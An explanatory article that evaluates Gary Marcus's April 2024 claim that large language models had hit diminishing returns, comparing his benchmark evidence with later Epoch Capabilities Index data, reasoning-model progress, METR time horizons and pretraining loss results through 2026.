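# Gary Marcus's April 2024 claim that large language models had reached diminishing returns

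## What did Marcus claim in April 2024, and on what evidence?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist who studies natural and artificial intelligence. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, Hoffmann counts him among the best-known sceptics of generative AI. Marcus mainly criticises large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In March 2022, Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which he called vastly better than the model before it.

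In mid-April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4's release, Marcus returned to his argument that deep learning was hitting a wall. *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, a short Substack post, argued that LLMs had improved little since GPT-4. He thought a plateau might be near, in which the best models would improve little or not at all, and that a financial correction could follow.

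### The quarrel with Mollick

The post opens by disputing a claim by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. Mollick had begun his 9 April 2024 post, *What just happened, what is happening next*, by saying that the best current estimates showed LLM capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus checked the study Mollick had linked and found that it measured something else.

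Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, wanted to know how fast the methods of pretraining had improved. (Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) They gathered about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard texts. Their starting point was a known relation between a model's prediction error, or loss L, its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

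L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow each year, to represent better methods getting more out of the same resources. They used the fit to estimate how long it takes before a fixed amount of computing power can achieve what previously required twice as much. Their estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is the interval Mollick gave as "5 to 14 months".

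The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. How much a model improves when its effective computing power doubles is a separate question. By the same paper's rough estimate, loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of computing power, so a doubling lowers loss by about 3.4%. Nobody has a good way to convert that drop into an amount of capability, and a small drop in loss may bring a large change in what a model can do. But there is no reason to call the improvement a doubling of capability, and Marcus was right to object.

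Marcus went too far in adding that the study "says literally nothing about capabilities improving". Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the gains in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms. He was right in his other two complaints, that past trends need not continue and that none of the data came from 2024. Ho and colleagues themselves say that future progress could be slower or faster, and that their method cannot give reliable detail over short periods. Their study therefore couldn't show whether progress had kept its pace in the thirteen months since GPT-4.

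Later work casts doubt even on the smooth halving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to one design change, the switch from an older type of network (the LSTM) to the transformer used in current LLMs. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. On this account, efficiency improves in rare jumps, so we can infer little about the next year from a year with little improvement.

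Marcus and Mollick also disagreed less than the post suggests. In his article, Mollick treated it as an open question whether the next generation of models would be much better, and he expected an answer soon.

### The MMLU plot

A graph that OpenAI had published for a new version of GPT-4 Turbo prompted Marcus's analysis. It compared only very recent models, and he wanted a longer history. MMLU was the only common benchmark on which he could find scores going back to GPT-2. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, which uses exam and practice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the test's designers estimated expert level at about 89.8%.

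The table below rebuilds the plot from published figures. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 figures come from Hendrycks and colleagues, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and the last from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of the company's test code and scores.

| Model | Released | MMLU score | Wrong answers | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 32.4% | 67.6% | extra training on question answering |
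| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | 56.1% | up to five examples in the prompt |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 70.0% | 30.0% | five examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 13.6% | five examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 86.7% | 13.3% | no examples, step-by-step reasoning |

Marcus seems to have used a higher figure for GPT-3. A reader quoted 54% from his plot, which fits the 53.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues list for a version with extra training. He also wrote that he could find no score for GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had printed it beside GPT-4's. Neither point much changes the overall pattern, in which scores rise sharply up to GPT-4 and then flatten.

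Marcus himself raised the obvious objection that a score cannot pass 100%, and added that the practical limit might be 95%. Near the top, a gain of a few points means more than it does lower down. A model that goes from 86% to 90% gains only four points, but its errors fall from 14 in a hundred questions to 10, a drop of more than a quarter. One reader who replied to Marcus proposed comparing the odds of a right answer instead. The odds are 6.7 to 1 at 87% and 13.3 to 1 at 93%, so a six-point gain nearly doubles them.

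This correction helps Marcus's opponents less than one might expect. GPT-4 made about three quarters fewer errors than GPT-3, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo made only about 2% fewer than GPT-4, which is almost no improvement on any scale. Later OpenAI models reached 93.3%, so there was still room to improve, and Marcus's "gut sense" that the real ceiling was higher was correct.

A better reason to distrust the flat end of the line is that OpenAI tested the two models differently. It tested GPT-4 straight out of pretraining, with five worked examples in the prompt, and Turbo as a finished chat model with none. Two weeks after Marcus's post, Mai and Liang (2024) complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often produced their MMLU scores inconsistently. OpenAI's April table, which the software index Ecosyste.ms preserves, includes an example.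 Anthropic had reported 86.8% for its Claude 3 Opus model, but OpenAI got about 84% when it ran the test itself. A 0.3-point gap between two models tested differently is therefore weak evidence of how much they differ.

MMLU also showed one of the smallest gains in OpenAI's own numbers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 64.5% in the January 2024 version to 73.4% in the April version. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 41.4% to 49.3%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the original GPT-4 had solved 67.0% and the new Turbo solved 88.2%, which cut the failures by nearly two thirds, though the difference in test method may account for part of that. Marcus called the improvements in OpenAI's graph "mostly modest", but a gain of nine points on MATH in under three months is hard to describe that way. He had a fair reason for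 choosing MMLU, its long history, but the choice made the slowdown look sharper than it was.

Marcus compared a gap of thirteen months with the gap of nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At the earlier average pace, thirteen months would have added about 16 points and taken the score past 100%. Using the higher GPT-3 figure, the score would have reached about 99%, still well above the estimated expert level. A plot of OpenAI's main models drawn thirteen months after GPT-3, in the summer of 2021, would have shown no successor to it.

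The plot also has no information about inputs. Diminishing returns, in the strict sense, means that each further unit of input, such as computing power, brings a smaller gain than the one before. OpenAI had declined to disclose how much computing power GPT-4 took. Marcus suspected that Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, in which case a great deal of input had produced very little improvement. A reader replied that Turbo was just meant to be a fast version of GPT-4, in which case nobody should have expected a large improvement. Nothing in the post shows which explanation is right, so the MMLU plot is evidence about a slowdown over time and only very indirectly about returns.

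### Connections, the cluster and the errors

Marcus turned to Connections, a daily *New York Times* puzzle, to avoid the ceiling. Players sort sixteen words into four groups of four, each with a hidden link. Many words seem to fit more than one group. Marcus guessed that bright people score 90% or more, and the models of early 2024 scored far lower.

Marcus's data came from Lech Mazur, who builds benchmarks for LLMs. In *All of Lech Mazur's Comments + Replies*, Mazur describes a test of 267 puzzles, with three different prompts for each and partial credit for puzzles the model partly solves. A model gets one attempt, while human players get four and a hint when they are one word away from a group. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2, Mistral Large 17.7, Claude 3 Opus 27.3 and GPT-4 Turbo 31.0.

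Marcus saw a big leap from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in these data and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. It is his best piece of evidence, since nothing stopped the scores from rising. But Mazur's early list has no entry for the original GPT-4, the model on which the comparison turns, so the list confirms only the distance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The puzzle is sensitive to method too. Julian Togelius's team at New York University found that GPT-4 solved about 29% of puzzles, and 39% when prompts led it through the reasoning step by step, according to NYU's *Can you solve Connections better than a computer?* Better prompting alone was worth ten points there. (The 29% counts whole solutions, so it doesn't compare directly with Mazur's scores.)

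Marcus then pointed out that some five to seven recent models had reached GPT-4's level and none was decisively ahead. This was not in dispute. Mollick had named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini as three models of roughly similar ability, and on Epoch AI's later capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the April version of GPT-4 Turbo ties with an Anthropic model from that February. The models would cluster like this if all the developers had reached the same limit, but also if slower companies had just caught up with the leader, since any company that goes on to surpass GPT-4 must first match it. In April 2024 there was no way to tell which explanation was right until the next models came out.

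The last kind of evidence was qualitative. Marcus said developers had not solved the problems he had warned about in 2022, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and "stupid errors". He cited a new blunder by GPT-4 Turbo and a press report. He was right that the problems remained, and OpenAI had conceded as much about GPT-4 in its technical report. But a single blunder shows only that errors exist, while a claim about the pace of progress needs evidence of how often they happen and whether they were getting rarer.

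### Responses in the spring of 2024

Mollick restated his case in May on different grounds, though not in reply to Marcus. New Savanna's blog post *Ethan Mollick on AI Superintelligence* (2024) quotes him arguing, without using the doubling, that many separate measures, taken together over time, are all "moving up and to the right". This is a better argument than the one Marcus attacked, because it doesn't depend on one benchmark or on a study of efficiency. But it leaves open the speed of improvement, which Marcus had questioned.

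OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) described it as level with GPT-4 Turbo on text, reasoning and coding. The advances were in speed, price, sound, images and languages other than English. In *GPT-4o hot take*, Marcus took this as support for his claim, which was reasonable for text. He added that every day without a GPT-5-level model was further evidence of diminishing returns. Each day was evidence, but very weak evidence, because the wait for GPT-4 had lasted almost three years and this one had lasted fourteen months.

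Some readers of the April post thought Marcus had a stronger argument in a paper he had discussed days earlier. It reported that models need exponentially more data for each equal improvement in performance. Unlike the MMLU plot, that finding is about returns on an input. Another reader asked him to predict how GPT-5 would perform on benchmarks where scores could still rise. The post gives no score or date, which makes its forecast harder to check. The freelance journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter later credited the forecast as an input to a similar prediction made that June.

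### Four claims

The post runs together four claims that can succeed or fail separately, and Marcus did not commit himself equally to all of them.

| Claim | Marcus's words | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown: progress had slowed since GPT-4 | "numerous signs that we have reached a period of diminishing returns" | asserted, on evidence he called "tentative" |
| Plateau: progress might stop | the wall "may finally be approaching" | a possibility |
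| Unreliability: hallucinations and stupid errors would linger | "If […] hallucinations and stupid errors do linger" | asserted for April 2024, conditional for the future |
| Correction: valuations could then fall | "we may well be in for a correction" | conditional on slowdown and unreliability |

The slowdown is the only one of the four claims that Marcus both stated as a finding and backed with numbers. He hedged the plateau with an "if" in the subtitle and a "may" in the text. He said flatly that LLMs still made the old errors, but he treated their persistence as a condition in his forecast. If progress really had slowed and the errors lingered, LLMs might "never be ready for prime time".

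The correction depends on that same "if". In the most extreme case, he wrote, OpenAI's $86 billion valuation could come to look like a "WeWork moment", a reference to the office-rental company whose value collapsed. He listed a few struggling AI companies as early signs. He expected that LLMs would still have a place, though a smaller one, and that reliable AI was "surely achievable", perhaps by starting over. In November, Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that the diminishing returns had arrived, dropping the earlier caution at least from the headline.

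Marcus also included a hedge that makes his forecast harder to test. He wrote that even if LLMs got top marks on every existing benchmark, there might still be a long way to go, because few benchmarks capture the complexity of the real world. That may well be true, but he had used two benchmarks to argue that progress had slowed, so he also has to accept benchmark results as evidence when they point the other way.

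## Did the models stop improving?

In April 2024 Marcus had to judge progress from MMLU and a word puzzle. The research group Epoch AI has since built a better measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if their scores come from different tests.

### How the index works

The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

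expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together, using only a large table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is rated as difficult if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

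ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its score should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A benchmark hardly separates models that are far above or below its difficulty, which was MMLU's problem by 2024. The index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 59 according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, with harder ones to separate the stronger models.

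The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including the temptation for developers to tune their models to the tests.

### The thirteen months, and what came after

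In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6, a gain of 1.4 points in thirteen months. The 90% ranges overlap so much that the true gain could have been zero. For comparison, an Epoch AI analysis that extended the index back to 2021 put GPT-4 about seven points above GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier.

Marcus was right that progress had slowed on this measure. GPT-4 kept the top score for eleven and a half months, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points at the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called this a record run, and in the September data no later model led for as long as four months. Part of the flat stretch may reflect how good GPT-4 was at release, when it scored about three points above the trend line for models of its kind.

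The table shows the best models from there on. To make the index points concrete, the last column gives the ARC-AGI score that the formula predicts for each model. The models' actual scores can differ.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 | 2% |
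| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 4% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 36% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 97% |

OpenAI's o1 came out eight months after Marcus's post and scored fifteen points above GPT-4 Turbo, more than ten times the gain over the thirteen months he had examined. This time the error ranges are far apart. The frontier kept rising by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026.

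### When did the pace change?

To date the change, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible meeting points for the lines and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024, which was days before Marcus's post. Scores rose about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it.

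The coincidence is striking, but the exact day is uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the fit, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, which covers the whole period Marcus wrote about. The fit also requires the lines to meet, so it may have placed the date earlier to account for a sudden jump in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The figure of 8 points a year is an average that includes the gain from GPT-4's release. At that rate, scores would have risen about nine points in thirteen months, but GPT-4 Turbo added 1.4.

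There is stronger evidence that the pace rose at all. Two lines fitted better than one in 90% of resampled datasets by one standard criterion, and in about 80% by another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. The speed-up was somewhere between 1.3 and 3.1 times.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes of curve by how well each predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape of the growth is uncertain. On the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside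 tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index days earlier, so the record needs checking before it is compared with these figures. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified error ranges and compare two models directly. Bogaart and colleagues reported that it moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

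Individual scores can move more than that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier given Astra 166, three points below its November figure. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the new method can't handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI enters 100% as 99.9%, and the results depend on that choice. Still, Fable 5.2 is more than eleven points above Fable 5 and almost 48 above GPT-4. Shifts of one to three points are too small to reverse either lead, but they matter for the claim that Fable 5.2 beat the trend. The trend line in the Epoch AI data would put a new record at about 168 in early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 is right at the upper edge of that range.

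### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. OpenAI has not published in detail how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

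Training starts from a model that has already been through pretraining. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, working included, and the program gives each attempt a reward r, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

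advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in the right attempts more probable and the words in the wrong ones less probable. It repeats this for many thousands of problems. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs hard problems that the model can solve some of the time.

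The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because attempts that use them succeed more often. DeepSeek used this method alone to train an early version of its model. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its written reasoning grew longer as training went on.

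Writing out more steps helps because an LLM does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word, or piece of a word, that it writes. If it answers at once, it has little computation with which to find the solution. Written steps give it more, along with a place to keep intermediate results and a chance to catch a mistake before it answers. The drawback is that each answer takes more computing power.

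This one invention may not account for all of the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and its data cannot separate their effects.

### Back to Connections

Scores on Connections, the word puzzle Marcus had used, stayed low at first. GPT-4o scored about 28 on Mazur's test, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 31.0. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 87.1.

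The puzzle suits a reasoning model. A player who settles too early on four plausible words finds that the remaining twelve don't fit together, and has to go back. Unlike a model that answers at once, a reasoning model writes out its working, so it can test a grouping and start again if it fails.

Memorising the published solutions to the *New York Times* puzzles can hardly explain the jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview, since OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end date for both models' training data. In February 2025 Mazur made the test harder by adding decoy words that belong to no group, which also makes a remembered solution less useful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.8 on the harder version in November 2025. The gap Marcus had pointed to has gone, although the scoring rules differ for people and models.

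Within five months, Marcus's best evidence for a slowdown had become evidence against any forecast of a plateau. It was fair evidence that the models of April 2024 were limited, but it did not show that LLMs in general had the same limits.

### Longer tasks

Connections puzzles and most benchmark questions are short. The evaluation group METR uses a measure closer to work, called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

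The figures that Epoch AI collected from METR show the same flat stretch and the same climb. GPT-4's time horizon was 5.4 minutes and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo's was 6.6, and their error ranges overlap almost entirely. The time horizon was 22 minutes for o1-preview, 39 for o1 and 137 for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 289 minutes (nearly five hours), about 44 times the figure for GPT-4 Turbo, which came out nineteen months earlier. Few of the tasks are that long, so the highest estimates are very uncertain, and the range for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty. Even the low end of that range is many times what any model could manage in April 2024.

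Epoch AI also found a speed-up in METR's time horizons, but it was smaller, at 40%, and began in October 2024, six months later than in the ECI. The two measures are not fully independent, since METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI. The time horizon also requires only a 50% chance of success, so a model with a five-hour horizon may be far from reliable on five-hour tasks.

### The Riemann hypothesis, and ordinary work

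On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. It is among the strongest counterexamples to the idea that LLMs had stopped improving near the level of GPT-4.

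Marcus responded that expert guidance and Lean had both been essential, and that success in fields where a computer can check the answer may not carry over to other fields.

Alpöge is the best source on expert guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected replies in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes the mathematician on having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus is right that an expert steered the work, but the expert did not supply the whole proof and leave the model to fill in details. A proof checker like Lean can reject false steps, which greatly helps anyone searching for a proof, but it does not come up with the true ones.

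Marcus's point about other fields is much stronger, and it fits what is known about how reasoning models learn. Their training requires a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Such programs are available for mathematics and code, and Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up rely heavily on those two subjects. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

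Progress is uneven even between the two favoured subjects. On single-field versions of the index, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it trailed Claude Fable 5.1. Models can also still fail at tasks that a computer can score. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to learn from experience.

The most direct evidence about work outside mathematics comes from Epoch's tests of models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026)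 reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

This limit is real, and Marcus anticipated it when he hedged about benchmarks missing the complexity of the world. Hong and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train for them. But the office tests measure how good the models are at one moment, not whether they are improving. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed every one. The tasks were different, so a score of 65% does not give a rate of progress, though it hardly looks like a standstill. Ho expected AI to be able to do his tasks by the end of the decade.

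## Did scaling bring diminishing returns even while models improved?

The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but that figure doesn't show how much computing power each point took. People debating Marcus's post often merge a claim about returns (each additional unit of computing power brings a smaller gain) with a claim about pace (models improve less this year than last). Marcus wrote of diminishing returns, but his evidence in April 2024 was about pace.

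Returns from scaling can diminish while models keep improving, even if the improvement doesn't slow down. If every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement, and developers use ten times as much every two years, models improve at a steady pace. But each improvement takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

### The power law

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that loss, the error in predicting text, falls as a power of the computing power C used in training, provided that the model and its data grow in step:

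L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by about 11% again. A loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, so each step lowers it by a little less and needs ten times the computing power of the last. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much. (This simple form leaves out the error that no model can remove, which makes the curve flatten sooner.)

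Scaling LLMs therefore brought diminishing returns in the strict sense years before Marcus's post. Developers kept scaling because they could use the curve to predict how well a larger model would do before paying to train it, and because small falls in loss had brought large gains in ability.

In an Econlib post, the economist Scott Sumner compared an LLM to a student who absorbs ten good economics books and then learns much less from the next hundred. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments in November 2024 that the returns "have always diminished, right from the start." He said researchers had measured this effect extensively and used the power laws to plan their models.

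Returns to scaling had always been diminishing, so LLMs could not have "reached" a point where they began to diminish. This doesn't show that all was well in 2024. Gwern himself thought the rumours of that month suggested that something had gone wrong beyond what the power law predicted. His reply also leaves open whether lower loss still led to more useful abilities, and whether anyone could afford to scale further.

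### "CONFIRMED"

Marcus relied on those rumours in the post declaring his April claim confirmed. He cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that developers were adding chips at the same rate but "not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". He also cited Amir Efrati, editor of the trade journal The Information, who had written on X that OpenAI's upcoming model, Orion, showed improvements in the GPT series slowing down.

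Bloomberg, as quoted by Econlib, reported that OpenAI had finished a first round of training Orion in September and that the model missed the company's performance target. It did poorly on coding questions that were not in its training data. Bloomberg added that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns from their costly new models.

This was evidence of disappointment, but disappointment depends on what the company had hoped for. Gwern listed several possible explanations for the reports. The training run might have failed technically. The model might have predicted text no better than before, or predicted it better without becoming more useful. Or OpenAI might not have scaled very far. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used at least 100 times as much computing power as the model before it. If Orion used only ten times as much as GPT-4, the power law would predict modest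 gains.

Marcus's claim had also narrowed from LLMs in general to scaling, though he still wrote in the headline of his November post that LLMs had reached the point of diminishing returns. He opened the post by warning that scaling, by which he meant adding data and computing power "without making fundamental architectural changes", would not continue forever. He did not mention o1-preview, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

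### Two disappointing releases

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its *Introducing GPT-4.5* described two ways to improve models, "unsupervised learning" (in effect, pretraining) and reasoning, and presented GPT-4.5 as an example of scaling the first. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists prices 15 times those of GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output, and calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

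Meta's Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025. Marcus (2025), in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, quoted the writer Andrei Burkov, who argued that even 2 trillion parameters and 30 trillion units of training text did not make a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models. Marcus concluded, "Scaling has run out". Epoch AI's data support Burkov's comparison, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring 133.0 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scoring 139.7. But this shows only that reasoning training was a better use of resources. More pretraining could still have improved the models, though by less for the same money.

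OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), called the model a "significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", while Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* gave the best-known explanation of the mood. Newport argued that larger models and more text had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that some time after GPT-4, companies found that further scaling brought smaller and smaller gains. From autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In this account, the refined models improved on particular benchmarks but no longer made broad leaps in practical ability.

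Newport was right about the shift, and the gains were skewed towards mathematics and code, but his forecast was wrong. He asked whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while, and the top ECI score then rose from 150.0 to 162.5 in ten months.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of pretraining. It very likely used less training computing power than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Part of the letdown came from the release schedule. GPT-5 scored almost 24 points above GPT-4 but only three above o3, which was less than four months old, so people who had used every model in between saw a small step.

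### Had pretraining run out?

A narrower version of Marcus's claim is that scaling pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and that progress from reasoning models hid this. Epoch AI's figures give this some support. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, while the frontier gained 14 a year after reasoning models arrived. But the 6-point figure is an average of two very different periods.

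| Models compared | Dates | ECI gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 | April 2024 to February 2025 | 10.0 | 11.3 |

Marcus wrote about the slow period. In the ten and a half months after that period, non-reasoning models improved almost as fast as frontier reasoning models later did, and the error ranges of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. The non-reasoning series ends with GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI, for simplicity, counts every later model as a reasoning model.

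Most of those ten points, though, probably came from better data and better training, including post-training, which had been improving for ordinary models too. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of small, fast models, had reached 135.8 three weeks before GPT-4.5 came out. GPT-4.5, a giant model, scored 1.8 points higher. So non-reasoning LLMs had not stalled, but their progress is weak evidence for the value of size alone.

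Better evidence arrived on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining results. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then average the negative logarithms:

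log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

This is the same quantity as the loss in the power law, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored about 0.904, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876, which corresponds to 42%. OpenAI tested versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

These results are the sceptics' best evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models were released almost three years apart. From 2023 to late 2025, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Even GPT-4.5's loss was only about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, whereas the 2020 power law predicts an 11% reduction for a tenfold increase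 in computing power. This comparison is loose because the law describes ordinary text rather than OpenAI's code, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used for either model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If pretraining had reached its limit in 2024, this acceleration should not have happened. More likely, OpenAI focused on post-training while it brought larger gains, then returned to pretraining. The flat years are still some evidence that pretraining was bringing lower returns than post-training, since a company short of computing power uses it where it brings the largest gains.

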